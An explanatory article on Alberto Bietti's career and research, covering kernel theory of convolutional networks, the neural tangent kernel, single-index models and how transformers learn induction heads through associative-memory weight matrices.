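# Alberto Bietti: career and research, from kernel theory at Inria to transformer theory at the Flatiron Institute

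## Bietti's career, collaborators and stated aims

Alberto Bietti is a research scientist at the Center for Computational Mathematics of the Flatiron Institute in New York, the in-house research institute of the Simons Foundation. He studies the mathematical theory of deep learning, which tries to explain why neural networks learn as well as they do. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training gradually adjusts them until the function fits a set of examples. Bietti first studied neural networks through kernel methods, an older branch of machine learning with well-developed mathematics, which he applied to networks that process images. Since about 2023, much of his theoretical work has concerned transformers, the networks behind large language models, and how their weights store and retrieve information.

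### Education and posts

Bietti earned degrees in France from MINES ParisTech, an engineering school, and the École Normale Supérieure, then worked as a software engineer at Quora, the question-and-answer website, according to *Alberto Bietti*, his Simons Foundation staff biography. The speaker's note to his Microsoft Research talk, *Invariance and Stability to Deformations of Deep Convolutional Representations*, adds that his master's degree was in applied mathematics, that he attended the École Normale Supérieure at Cachan, outside Paris, and that he worked at Quora for two years. The earliest paper in dblp's bibliography of his work, *Alberto Bietti*, dates from 2015 and is about splitting audio recordings into segments. One of its co-authors, Francis Bach, hosted him at Inria Paris five years later.

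He did his doctorate in Grenoble at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. His supervisor, Julien Mairal, gives the dates as 2016 to 2019 in *Students*. Bietti belonged to Inria's Thoth team and to a joint centre of Inria and Microsoft Research. His thesis, *Foundations of deep convolutional models through kernel methods*, won one of the eight academic thesis prizes that Université Grenoble Alpes awarded in May 2020. Thirteen doctoral schools from all disciplines had put forward candidates, according to the university's *2020 Thesis Award* (2020).

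Bietti wrote most of his papers from these years with Mairal as his only co-author. They cover an optimisation method, how image networks respond to small deformations of their input, and the kernels that describe very wide networks. Mairal (2019), in *Invariance and Stability to Deformations of Deep Convolutional Representations*, told an audience in Eindhoven that the deformation work was "in large parts the work of Alberto Bietti".

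The Simons Foundation mentions Bietti's time at Microsoft Research without giving dates. A footnote in Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, records a visit to the company's New York laboratory, with funding from the Microsoft–Inria centre. The first version of that paper appeared in February 2018, so the visit most likely took place during the doctorate.

Bietti was a postdoctoral researcher with Bach at Inria Paris for part of 2020, and the two wrote a paper on whether depth helps a network in the kernel setting. Later that year he moved to the Center for Data Science at New York University (NYU), where he was a faculty fellow until 2022. His closest collaborator there was Joan Bruna. The two worked with Luca Venturi, Clayton Sanford and others on papers about symmetry in learning problems and what shallow networks can learn. Bruna was still a co-author of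 his in 2024.

Bietti most likely went to Meta AI next. The Simons Foundation gives no dates for this stay either, but his NYU fellowship ended in 2022, his Flatiron post began in August 2023, and his papers are consistent with a stay between the two. From November 2022 he published with Vivien Cabannes. In June 2023 he, Cabannes, Diane Bouchacourt, Hervé Jégou and Léon Bottou published *Birth of a Transformer*, the paper that turned his research towards language models.

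At the Flatiron Institute, Bietti has continued his work with Cabannes. His co-authors on more recent transformer theory include Eshaan Nichani, Jason Lee and Denny Wu. He has also worked on optimisation, including why Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, does better on them than plain gradient descent. The bibliography site CSAuthors, in *Alberto Bietti*, lists at least 52 papers between 2015 and 2025, though some appear twice, as a preprint and in published form.

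### Bandits, privacy, scientific models and a theorem prover

A sizeable part of this output lies outside the theory of neural networks. During his visit to Microsoft, Bietti worked on contextual bandits, a type of learning problem in which a program chooses one of several actions in a given situation and receives feedback on that action only. For example, a website that recommends a film can record whether the visitor clicked on it, but gets no information about the films it did not show. The program therefore has to explore by sometimes trying an action that does not look best.

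Bietti and two colleagues wanted to know which of the many exploration algorithms work in practice. Real bandit data are hard to use for this because nobody knows how the untried actions would have turned out. The researchers instead took more than 500 ordinary datasets with known answers, treated each possible label as an action, and hid every outcome except that of the chosen action. RegCB, an algorithm that judges uncertain actions optimistically, did best overall. A greedy algorithm that always takes the action that currently looks best came a surprisingly close second, because the variety of situations often led it to explore enough by accident.

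They also compared ways of learning from the partial feedback. The simplest divides the observed cost by the probability $p$ with which the program chose the action, and estimates the cost of every other action as zero. This estimate is correct on average but varies greatly when $p$ is small. Fitting a cost predictor directly, with each observation weighted by $1/p$, tended to work better. They acknowledge that the study is limited as advice for live systems, because greedy choice can fail arbitrarily badly where deliberate exploration matters, and the simulated problems do not change over time as real ones do.

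A second collaboration with Langford concerned privacy. In federated learning, many users keep their own data and send only model updates to a central server. A model trained on one user's data alone reveals nothing to others, but it has little data to learn from. A shared model has far more data, but protecting each user's contribution reduces its accuracy somewhat. In *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022) proved guarantees for coordinating local models with a private shared model, and found that this improves the balance between accuracy and privacy.

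Two months after he arrived at the Flatiron Institute, Bietti appeared on three papers about foundation models for science, which are large models trained on broad scientific data for use in many tasks. xVal represents numbers in a language model as continuous quantities instead of strings of digits. AstroCLIP links different kinds of observation of the same galaxy, and Multiple Physics Pretraining trains one model on several physical systems at once. All three papers have the same fourteen authors, including Siavash Golkar, Miles Cranmer and Shirley Ho, and Bietti is listed in the middle each time. The papers are team projects rather than statements of his own research programme.

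The same caution applies to Bietti's part in Aristotle, an automated theorem prover from the company Harmonic. The report *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) lists its contributors, including Bietti, alphabetically and does not state his role. According to the report, the system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One part of the system drafts an informal proof and breaks it into small lemmas. A search algorithm guided by a large transformer then tries to prove each lemma formally, and a separate solver handles geometry.

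### The case for kernels

Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many functions. A learning method therefore needs a built-in tendency to select some functions over others, called its inductive bias. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small filter at every position of an image, which favours functions that treat a cat similarly wherever it appears. A method needs fewer examples when its inductive bias suits the problem.

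In *On the Benefits of Convolutional Models*, a talk at NYU, Bietti (2022) observed that images, text and graphs have too many dimensions for learning without prior structure. He asked how convolutional networks capture that structure, which is the question behind the first half of his career. A year earlier, in *Foundations of deep convolutional models through kernel methods*, Bietti (2021) had described another puzzle, that simple gradient methods train deep networks with apparent ease even though these networks have more weights than they seem to need and can represent almost anything.

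His tool for both questions was the kernel. A kernel is a function $K$ that scores the similarity of two inputs and equals an inner product of their feature vectors:

$$K(x,x')=\langle \Phi(x),\Phi(x')\rangle .$$

Here $\Phi$ is a fixed rule that turns an input into a list of features, possibly an infinitely long one. Take an input with two coordinates and the kernel $K(x,x')=(x_1x_1'+x_2x_2')^2$. Multiplying out the square shows that its features are $x_1^2$, $\sqrt2\,x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. The functions that this kernel can represent are the weighted sums of those features,

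$$f(x)=a\,x_1^2+b\,x_1x_2+c\,x_2^2 ,$$

and together they form its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The space comes with a norm, which measures how complex each function is. In the example $\|f\|^2=a^2+b^2/2+c^2$. The inductive bias is now in plain view: this kernel cannot represent the function $f(x)=x_1$ at all, and among the functions it can represent, a kernel method prefers those with a small norm. It typically looks for the $f$ that minimises

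$$\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2 ,$$

where the first term measures the error on the examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily complexity counts.

The norm also limits how fast a function can change. For any two inputs,

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le \|f\|\cdot\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\| .$$

If two images have nearly the same features, a function of small norm must give them nearly the same output. The right-hand side separates the learned function from the representation of the data, which are tangled together in an ordinary network. Mairal (2020), in *From kernel methods to deep learning*, presented this separation as a main attraction of the kernel view. Bietti made the same case at Microsoft Research, arguing that one can study the representation $\Phi$ by itself and that the norm then controls both the stability of a learned model and how well it generalises to new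 data.

None of this would say much about neural networks if kernels had nothing to do with them. The connection runs through width. Take a network with a single layer of units, each of which computes $s(w^\top x)$ for a random weight vector $w$ and a fixed nonlinear function $s$. As the number of units goes to infinity, the similarity between the network's responses to two inputs settles down to

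$$K(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[s(w^\top x)\,s(w^\top x')\bigr],$$

which is a kernel, and for many choices of $s$ and of the weight distribution it has an exact formula. Mairal (2019), in *A Kernel Point of View on Convolutional Neural Networks, part II*, traces the idea to the doctoral thesis of Radford Neal. Bietti relied on a related fact, that kernels also appear when one trains infinitely wide networks under certain conditions. The weakness of the approach is that $\Phi$ stays fixed, whereas a practical network changes its representation of the data as it learns.

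### The case for looking inside transformers

Bietti's stated reason for studying language models is more practical. In the abstract of *Transformers and Associative Memories*, a seminar at the Flatiron Institute, he wrote that wider deployment creates a growing need to understand the models' internal mechanisms "in order to make them more reliable". He did not name a specific failure that this understanding would fix. He took no position on AI risk or governance there or in the abstracts of his earlier talks.

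The internal mechanisms are those of the transformer, which processes text as a sequence of tokens, usually words or parts of words. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that are adjusted during training. It also marks the order of the tokens, in the simplest design by adding to each embedding a second vector that depends on the token's position. The model then passes the resulting vectors $x_1,\dots,x_T$ through a stack of layers of two alternating kinds.

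An attention layer moves information between positions. At position $t$ the model computes a query from $x_t$, and from every vector $x_s$ up to and including that position it computes a key and a value. It compares the query with each key and adds a weighted sum of the values to $x_t$:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t+\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{ts}\,W_OW_V x_s,\qquad \alpha_{ts}\propto \exp\!\bigl((W_Kx_s)^\top (W_Qx_t)\bigr).$$

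The weights $\alpha_{ts}$ sum to one, so a position whose key matches the query well contributes most of what the model copies. Training adjusts the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. One set of these matrices makes up an attention head, and a layer normally has several heads in parallel.

A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies $x_t$ by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to $x_t$. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the final vector $x_T$ with that token's output vector, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. During training, gradient descent adjusts all the matrices and embeddings so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

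The subject of Bietti's seminar was the balance between two kinds of knowledge that a transformer needs to predict well. Global knowledge comes from the training data and is stored in the model's weights, which allows it to complete "the capital of France is" with "Paris". In-context knowledge comes from the text at hand. In a story about a woman named Ilse Varga, for example, the model should predict "Varga" after the next "Ilse", even if the two names never appeared together in its training data.

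## Kernel theory of neural networks at Inria and NYU

Bietti's research on neural networks began with images. In his thesis, he studied why convolutional networks tolerate small shifts and deformations in an image, and which design choices strengthen this tolerance. For example, two handwritten 5s can differ greatly pixel by pixel because their positions and strokes vary slightly, yet a convolutional network usually gives both the same label.

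### A kernel built like a convolutional network

In *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (2017), Bietti and Mairal studied a kernel whose feature map $\Phi$ is structured like a convolutional network. It extends a design Mairal had introduced a few years earlier. The input is an image $x$ with a vector of values at each location $u$, such as the three colour intensities of a pixel. Each layer $k$ applies three operations.

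Patch extraction, $P_k$, replaces the value at each location with the whole patch of values around it, for instance a 3×3 square. Kernel mapping, $M_k$, turns each patch $z$ into a feature vector, usually an infinitely long one. The similarity of two such vectors is

$$K_k(z,z')=\kappa_k(\cos\beta)\,\|z\|\,\|z'\| ,$$

where $\beta$ is the angle between the two patches and $\kappa_k$ is a fixed function such as $\kappa_k(u)=e^{u-1}$. In an ordinary network, learned filters and a nonlinear function do this job. The mapping preserves the length of every patch and never moves two patches further apart. Pooling, $A_k$, averages the features of neighbouring locations with Gaussian weights of width $\sigma_k$. After $n$ layers the representation is

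$$\Phi(x)=A_nM_nP_n\cdots A_1M_1P_1A_0\,x ,$$

where $A_0$ is a slight initial blur of the kind that any camera sensor produces.

The long feature vectors retain the detail that pooling might seem to destroy. Bietti and Mairal proved that one can in principle recover the original image exactly, as long as no layer reduces the resolution by a factor larger than its patch size.

### The stability bound

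A warp moves the content of an image by a displacement $\tau(u)$ that can vary from place to place, which gives the new image $L_\tau x(u)=x(u-\tau(u))$. Bietti and Mairal took their definition of stability from the mathematician Stéphane Mallat, who had analysed networks with fixed wavelet filters. A representation is stable to deformations if

$$\|\Phi(L_\tau x)-\Phi(x)\|\le\bigl(C_1\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty+C_2\|\tau\|_\infty\bigr)\|x\| .$$

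The quantity $\|\tau\|_\infty$ is the largest displacement in the image, and $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty$ measures how quickly the displacement changes between neighbouring places, and so how strongly the warp stretches or bends the image locally. A plain shift by five pixels has $\|\tau\|_\infty=5$ and $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty=0$. Stretching a 200-pixel-wide image by 2% from its left edge gives $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty=0.02$ and moves the right edge by about four pixels. Small values of $C_2$ and $C_1$ therefore mean that shifts and local distortions, respectively, hardly matter.

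For all warps with $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty\le 1/2$, Bietti and Mairal proved that their kernel satisfies the inequality with

$$C_1=c_1(1+n),\qquad C_2=\frac{c_2}{\sigma_n}.$$

The proof relies on the fact that shifting an image before extracting patches gives the same result as shifting afterwards, and the same holds for kernel mapping and pooling. Every layer therefore preserves a shift exactly, and how much of it remains visible depends only on $\sigma_n$, the width of the last average. With a warp, each layer adds an error of at most a constant times $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty$, which gives the factor $1+n$.

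Deeper networks can have a smaller $C_1$ despite that factor, because they can use smaller patches and $c_1$ depends on patch size. If $r$ is the width of a patch relative to the resolution of the layer below, $c_1$ grows like $r^3$ for two-dimensional images. Smaller patches require more layers to reach the same final pooling width, but only about $\log(\sigma_n/\sigma_0)/\log r$ of them, where $\sigma_0$ is the width of the initial blur. $C_1$ therefore grows like $r^3/\log r$. Going from $r=9$ to $r=3$ doubles the number of layers but makes this expression about thirteen times smaller. This suggests using the smallest useful patches, pooling gradually, and adding layers until the network tolerates shifts as well as the task requires. Designers of image networks had already settled on 3×3 filters by trial and error.

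The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee for every possible signal, including those that look nothing like photographs, so a representation may be much more stable in practice than the bound suggests. The bound also weakens slowly as the initial blur shrinks, while Mallat's bound for wavelet networks does not. Bietti and Mairal checked the trends on handwritten digits with a two-layer version of the kernel. The distance between a 5 and its warped copies grew almost in proportion to the size of the warp. Larger patches increased the distances, and wider final pooling reduced the effect of shifts.

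### From stable features to stable predictions

A useful classifier also needs stable predictions. A warp changes the prediction $f(x)$ by at most the RKHS norm $\|f\|$ times the change in $\Phi(x)$, so a function of small norm inherits the stability of $\Phi$. Bietti and Mairal proved that the RKHS contains convolutional networks with learned filters, provided that their nonlinear function is smooth, so the bound applies to these networks too. The usual choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), computes $\max(0,u)$ and has a kink at zero, so the result covers only smooth approximations of it.

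This suggests penalising $\|f\|$ while training an ordinary network, which Bietti, Mialon and colleagues tested in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The norm of a real network is too hard to compute, so they bounded it from below and above. The steepest slope of the network's output with respect to its input gives a lower bound, because $\Phi$ never moves two inputs further apart. An upper bound comes from the spectral norm of each layer, the largest factor by which the layer's filters can stretch a vector.

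One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 1,000 training images instead of the usual 50,000. The table gives test accuracy for two standard networks, trained without altered copies of the images. Weight decay, the ordinary regularisation method, penalises large weights.

| Training method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 43.95% | 37.09% |
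| Slope penalty | 46.37% | 44.97% |
| Slope penalty and spectral-norm limit | 46.80% | 44.92% |

The gain is modest for one network and large for the other. The researchers set aside 10,000 labelled images to tune each method, far more than anyone with 1,000 training images would have, so the results reflect favourable tuning. On separate small protein-classification tasks with 100 sequences each, the best combination of bounds raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.63. The theory motivates these methods but does not guarantee their results, because both networks use ReLU and the penalties only approximate the norm.

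### The neural tangent kernel

A fixed representation with a trained function on top corresponds to a network in which only the last layer learns. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler described a kernel for the case where all layers learn. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of a network and $\theta_0$ for their random starting values. Write $\psi(x)$ for the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta_0$. If the weights stay close to where they started, then

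$$f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)\approx\psi(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0) .$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, and the gradient $\psi(x)$ is a fixed feature vector for the input $x$. In a sufficiently wide network with suitable starting values, the weights barely change and the approximation holds throughout training. Researchers call this lazy training. As the width goes to infinity, the inner product of two such gradients converges to the neural tangent kernel, or NTK.

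Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, worked out which functions this kernel favours. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and inputs of length one, the kernel depends only on $u=\langle x,x'\rangle$:

$$K(x,x')=u\,\kappa_0(u)+\kappa_1(u),\qquad \kappa_0(u)=1-\frac{\arccos u}{\pi}.$$

The term $\kappa_1$ is the kernel of a network in which only the output weights are trained. Training the first layer as well adds the term with $\kappa_0$, which changes the kernel's properties.

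A feature map is Lipschitz if the distance between two feature vectors never exceeds a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. The convolutional kernel of 2017 has this property, and its stability proof relies on it. The NTK does not. Take two unit vectors at an angle of $\alpha$ radians and write $\varphi_0$ for the features that belong to $\kappa_0$. Their squared distance is

$$\|\varphi_0(x)-\varphi_0(x')\|^2=2-2\kappa_0(\cos\alpha)=\frac{2\alpha}{\pi}.$$

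At $\alpha=0.01$ the features are about 0.08 apart, eight times the distance between the inputs. At $\alpha=0.0001$ they are about 0.008 apart, eighty times that distance, and the ratio grows without limit as the inputs approach each other. This happens because the slope of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. A small change in the input switches a fraction $\alpha/\pi$ of the random units on or off, and each switch changes the gradient abruptly.

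Bietti and Mairal found that a weaker property, similar to Hölder smoothness, still holds. For inputs of length one, the distance between the $\varphi_0$ features is at most the square root of the distance between the inputs. For convolutional networks, this leads to a stability bound with a term in $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty^{1/2}$, so a local distortion of 0.01 enters the bound as 0.1. On handwritten digits, small warps moved the NTK's features away from those of the original image faster than they moved the older kernel's features.

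In exchange, the NTK can represent more functions. A function on the unit sphere in $p$ dimensions splits into components of increasing frequency $k$, much as a sound splits into tones. The kernel has an eigenvalue $\mu_k$ for each frequency, and a function whose component at frequency $k$ has size $a_k$ has the norm

$$\|f\|^2=\sum_k \frac{a_k^2}{\mu_k}.$$

A component at frequency $k$ adds more to a function's squared RKHS norm when $\mu_k$ is small. Bietti and Mairal proved that the NTK's eigenvalues shrink like $k^{-p}$, while those of the kernel for training only the last layer shrink like $k^{-(p+2)}$. Constants aside, a component at frequency 20 therefore adds 1/400 as much to the squared norm under the NTK. They expected the NTK's greater flexibility to help when data are plentiful and to hurt when data are scarce, because a smoother kernel is safer with little data.

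Real networks have finite width, so they do not belong to the NTK's function space, and Bietti and Mairal warned that they may be less stable than the kernel suggests, at least away from their training data. They cited evidence that lazy training may be relevant to the early stages of training and to the outermost layers. Lazy training does not explain why the first layers of image networks develop filters that detect edges and textures. Those filters come from feature learning, in which training changes the representation itself.

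### What depth adds to a kernel

In *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, Bietti and Bach (2020) studied fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They proved that the kernel's eigenvalues shrink at the same rate at every depth, so the kernel hardly changes as layers are added. A kernel that explained why deep networks usually outperform shallow ones in practice ought to change more.

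The proof looks at the kernel for nearly identical or nearly opposite inputs, where $u$ is close to 1 or $-1$. Near 1 one can write $u=1-t$ and expand the kernel in powers of the small number $t$. The first power that is not a whole number, $t^\nu$, sets the decay of the eigenvalues, which is $k^{-p-2\nu+1}$. For $\kappa_1$ the expansion is

$$\kappa_1(1-t)\approx 1-t+c\,t^{3/2},$$

so $\nu=3/2$ and the eigenvalues shrink like $k^{-(p+2)}$. When all layers but the last keep their random weights, adding a layer amounts to applying $\kappa_1$ once more:

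$$\kappa_1\bigl(\kappa_1(1-t)\bigr)\approx 1-t+2c\,t^{3/2}.$$

The constant has doubled but the exponent is the same, and adding more layers does not change the exponent. A similar calculation with $\nu=1/2$ covers the NTK. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, NTKs with two to five layers all scored between 98.46% and 98.53%. Bietti and Bach concluded that kernels are unsatisfactory for explaining the power of depth in these networks.

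The title somewhat overstates the theorem. Two kernels with the same rate of decay can represent the same functions, but their constants differ. *Mind the spikes* (2023) shows that this difference can matter by constructing a sequence of kernels that all share one function space. With any single kernel from the sequence, predictions do not converge to the best possible ones as the dataset grows, but they do if one moves along the sequence at the same time. The paper therefore calls the view that depth does not matter in the NTK regime "too simplified".

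Bietti and Bach had left open whether depth helps convolutional kernels. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (Bietti, 2021) showed that it does. With one layer, the kernel's functions are sums of the form $\sum_u g_u(x_u)$, where each term depends on a single patch $x_u$. Pooling penalizes rapid changes in $g_u$ across positions $u$, so the kernel favours functions that respond similarly to a pattern wherever it appears. A second layer adds terms $g_{uv}(x_u,x_v)$ that depend on two or more patches together, such as an eye and a nearby ear.

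On the full CIFAR-10 training set, a two-layer kernel reached 87.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 80.9% with a linear second layer, which removes the interactions between patches. It was 86.9% with a quadratic second layer, which allows interactions only between pairs of patches, so pairs account for most of the difference. Pooling had a larger effect. With 10,000 training images, a kernel without pooling stayed below 40%, while comparable kernels with it reached about 80%.

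Bietti also proved bounds on the number of examples needed. If the true function applies the same $g$ to every patch and adds up the results, and patches at different positions are unrelated, then averaging over the whole image divides the number of examples the bound requires by the number of positions. Natural images satisfy these assumptions only roughly, since neighbouring patches resemble each other.

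These kernels still cannot replace networks. The best reached 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and computing the similarities for the whole dataset took about ten hours on 1,000 processor cores. The two networks in the regularisation experiments reached 91% and 93% when trained on the full dataset with altered copies of the images. Later theoretical work also showed limits to what wide convolutional networks can learn in the kernel regime. *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* confirms that the kernel's eigenvalues reflect the hierarchical structure of a deep network, but it also shows that functions produced by infinitely wide deep networks are too rich to learn efficiently from high-dimensional data.

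### Learning a hidden direction

At NYU, Bietti turned to a problem in which a network has to learn its features. In a single-index model, the output depends on a high-dimensional input $x$ only through its projection onto one unknown direction $\theta^*$:

$$y=f_*(\langle\theta^*,x\rangle)+\text{noise}.$$

The function $f_*$, called the link function, is also unknown. A doctor's risk score has this form if it combines a hundred measurements into one weighted sum and then converts that sum to a risk using a curve. A kernel whose features treat all directions alike cannot concentrate on the one direction that the output depends on.

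Bietti, Bruna and colleagues, in *Learning Single-Index Models with Shallow Neural Networks* (2022), analysed a simplified network for inputs whose $d$ coordinates are independent Gaussian variables. All $N$ hidden units share one direction $\theta$:

$$G(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N c_i\,\max\bigl(0,\ \varepsilon_i\langle\theta,x\rangle-b_i\bigr).$$

The offsets $b_i$ and signs $\varepsilon_i$ keep their random starting values, while training adjusts $\theta$ and the output weights $c_i$. The network thus combines the two regimes, since it learns the direction as a feature and fits the link function with fixed random features, as a kernel method would.

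With unlimited data, training can stop only where $\theta$ points along $\pm\theta^*$ or is perpendicular to it. Training could get stuck near the perpendicular directions because it starts close to them. In high dimensions, a random initial $\theta$ is almost perpendicular to $\theta^*$, with an overlap $m=\langle\theta,\theta^*\rangle$ of roughly $1/\sqrt d$.

The difficulty of escaping depends on the link function's information exponent $s$. To find it, one writes $f_*$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin $1,\ z,\ z^2-1,\ z^3-3z$, and takes the degree of the first one that appears, constants aside. The function $z^3$ has $s=1$, because it equals $(z^3-3z)+3z$ and so contains a linear part. The function $z^3-3z$ has $s=3$. Near the perpendicular positions, the slope that pulls $\theta$ towards the right answer is about $m^{s-1}$, or $d^{-(s-1)/2}$ at the start. With $n$ examples,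 random error in the measured slope is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The pull exceeds the error once

$$n\gtrsim d^{\,s}.$$

For $d=100$ and $s=3$, that means about a million examples. Bietti and colleagues proved this estimate for $s\ge3$, up to logarithmic factors. For $s=1$ and $s=2$, their proof requires about $d^2$ and $d^{2.5}$ examples, and they note that replacing the ReLU with a smooth function may reduce both to $d^s$. After a final step that refits the output weights on fresh data, the remaining error in the link function shrinks at a rate that does not depend on $d$.

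The result is close to the best possible for gradient descent with small steps, given an earlier lower bound of about $d^{s-1}$ examples. Other algorithms need only about $d^{\lceil s/2\rceil}$ examples for certain polynomials. The theorem also assumes that the direction trains alone at first and that the steps are infinitely small, neither of which is true of ordinary training. Its guarantee covers only about half of all random starts.

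Related work shows more directly that a network that learns features can need far fewer examples than the NTK. Mousavi-Hosseini et al. (2022) proved in *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* that stochastic gradient descent can learn single-index models with a monotone link function from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. In the kernel regime, the number needed to learn a polynomial of degree $q$ grows at least as fast as $d$ raised to a power proportional to $q$.

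*On Learning Gaussian Multi-index Models with Gradient Flow* (2023) extends the problem to targets that depend on several hidden directions, still assuming Gaussian inputs. In *On Single-Index Models beyond Gaussian Data*, Zweig, Pillaud-Vivien and Bruna note that the theory of the information exponent grew out of work on Gaussian inputs, and ask how much of it holds for other distributions.

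## How transformers learn induction heads: the work at Meta

At Meta AI, Bietti began studying induction heads, a circuit that language models acquire during training. The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers that work together. Once a text has contained "a b", they predict b the next time a appears. For example, after reading the name "Ilse Varga" once, a model can complete "Ilse" with "Varga". Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had discovered the circuit, and Nelson Elhage and colleagues described it in small transformers in 2021. A year later, Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads emerge in a distinct phase of training, when the model's ability to learn from its context also rises sharply, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

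It was less clear how gradient descent builds the circuit from random matrices. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues studied this in a transformer small enough to examine matrix by matrix.

### A task that needs two layers

The researchers generated artificial text from the statistics of Shakespeare's plays. The vocabulary has 65 characters, and each character follows the previous one as often as it does in the plays, except after a few trigger characters in each sequence. Within a sequence, the same output character always follows a given trigger, but that output changes from one sequence to the next. If "t" is a trigger, "k" might follow every "t" in one sequence and "w" in another.

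The model therefore needs global knowledge of which character pairs are common in Shakespeare to predict what follows an ordinary character, but after a trigger that has already occurred, it has to look up the earlier occurrence. On these repeated triggers, a two-layer transformer predicted the right character more than 99% of the time when all sequences used the same triggers, and 95% of the time when the triggers varied. A one-layer transformer reached only about 55%. One layer of attention can match the current "t" with an earlier "t", but the answer is the character after the earlier "t", and the vector at that character's position does not yet contain any information about the "t" before it.

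### Weight matrices as associative memories

Bietti and colleagues described what the trained matrices contain by treating them as associative memories. Let $u_i$ be the vectors for a set of inputs and $v_j$ the vectors for a set of outputs. An associative memory is a matrix of the form

$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_ju_i^\top ,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between input $i$ and output $j$. If the vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other, then $v_j^\top W u_i=\alpha_{ij}$, so multiplying by $W$ retrieves exactly the links of input $i$.

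Random unit vectors in many dimensions come close to this ideal, since their inner products are only about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.06 for $d=256$. Each lookup therefore returns the right link plus a little interference from the others. Bietti later studied how many pairs can be stored before this interference causes errors. Multiplying an embedding by a random matrix also produces a new vector that is nearly orthogonal to all the old ones, so the model can give the same character two separate labels, one for "this is a" and another for "the previous character was a".

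Gradient descent produces matrices of this form without any special design. Suppose that $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into scores $v_k^\top Wx$ for the possible outputs $k$, and that the model converts the scores into probabilities $\hat p(k\mid x)$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k\bigl(\mathbf 1\{y=k\}-\hat p(k\mid x)\bigr)\,v_kx^\top\Bigr],$$

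where $y$ is the correct output and $\mathbf 1\{y=k\}$ equals 1 if $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise. This is a weighted sum of outer products. Take $N$ equally common inputs with one correct output each, and start from $W=0$, where every output has probability $1/N$. After a single step, the correct links have strength $\frac{\eta}{N}\bigl(1-\frac1N\bigr)$ and all the others $-\frac{\eta}{N^2}$. With 65 characters, a correct link is 64 times as strong as a wrong one and has the opposite sign.

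### The circuit, matrix by matrix

Three associative memories are enough to build an induction head. Write $e_k$ for the embedding of character $k$, $w_k$ for its output vector, $p_t$ for the vector that marks position $t$, and $R$ for the fixed random matrix $W_OW_V$ of the first layer. Superscripts give the layer. Bietti and colleagues showed that the following matrices work:

$$W_K^1=\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top,\qquad W_K^2=\sum_k e_k\,(Re_k)^\top,\qquad W_O^2=\sum_k w_k\,(W_V^2e_k)^\top .$$

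Suppose that "a b" occupies positions 7 and 8 and that a second "a" stands at position 50.

The matrix $W_K^1$ makes the first-layer head attend to the previous position. It maps $p_7$ to $p_8$, so the key at position 7 matches the query at position 8. The head then copies $Re_a$ to position 8, whose vector now encodes both the current character, b, and the previous one, a.

The query at position 50 contains $e_a$. The second-layer matrix $W_K^2$ turns the label $Re_a$ at position 8 into $e_a$, which matches the query. The second head therefore attends to position 8 and copies $W_V^2e_b$ from there. The matrix $W_O^2$ then turns this vector into $w_b$, which raises the score of "b" as the next character.

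### The order of learning

To test whether training finds these matrices, the researchers trained only those three and a single matrix $W_F$, which replaced the feed-forward layer and could store the global character pairs. They fixed the query matrices to the identity and left the embeddings, position vectors, output vectors and value matrices at their random starting values.

They tracked each matrix with a recall probe, which measures the share of inputs for which the strongest link leads to the correct partner. For $W_K^1$, this is the share of positions $t$ whose strongest link is to $t-1$. The probes can show that one part of the circuit is in place even before the whole circuit improves the predictions.

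When all four matrices were trained, the model learned the global pairs quickly and the induction head more slowly. To find out why, Bietti and colleagues trained the circuit alone and froze some of its matrices for the first 300 steps. The two key matrices learned nothing useful until $W_O^2$ had learned its links. $W_O^2$ could learn by itself, even while attention was spread evenly over the whole sequence and predictions were poor. Averaged over many sequences whose answer is "b", only "b" itself appears more often than usual, which is enough to link $W_V^2e_b$ to $w_b$. Once that link exists, attending to the right position reduces the loss, so the key matrices receive a useful gradient. $W_K^2$ was easier to learn before $W_K^1$ than the other way round, so the circuit forms from the output backwards.

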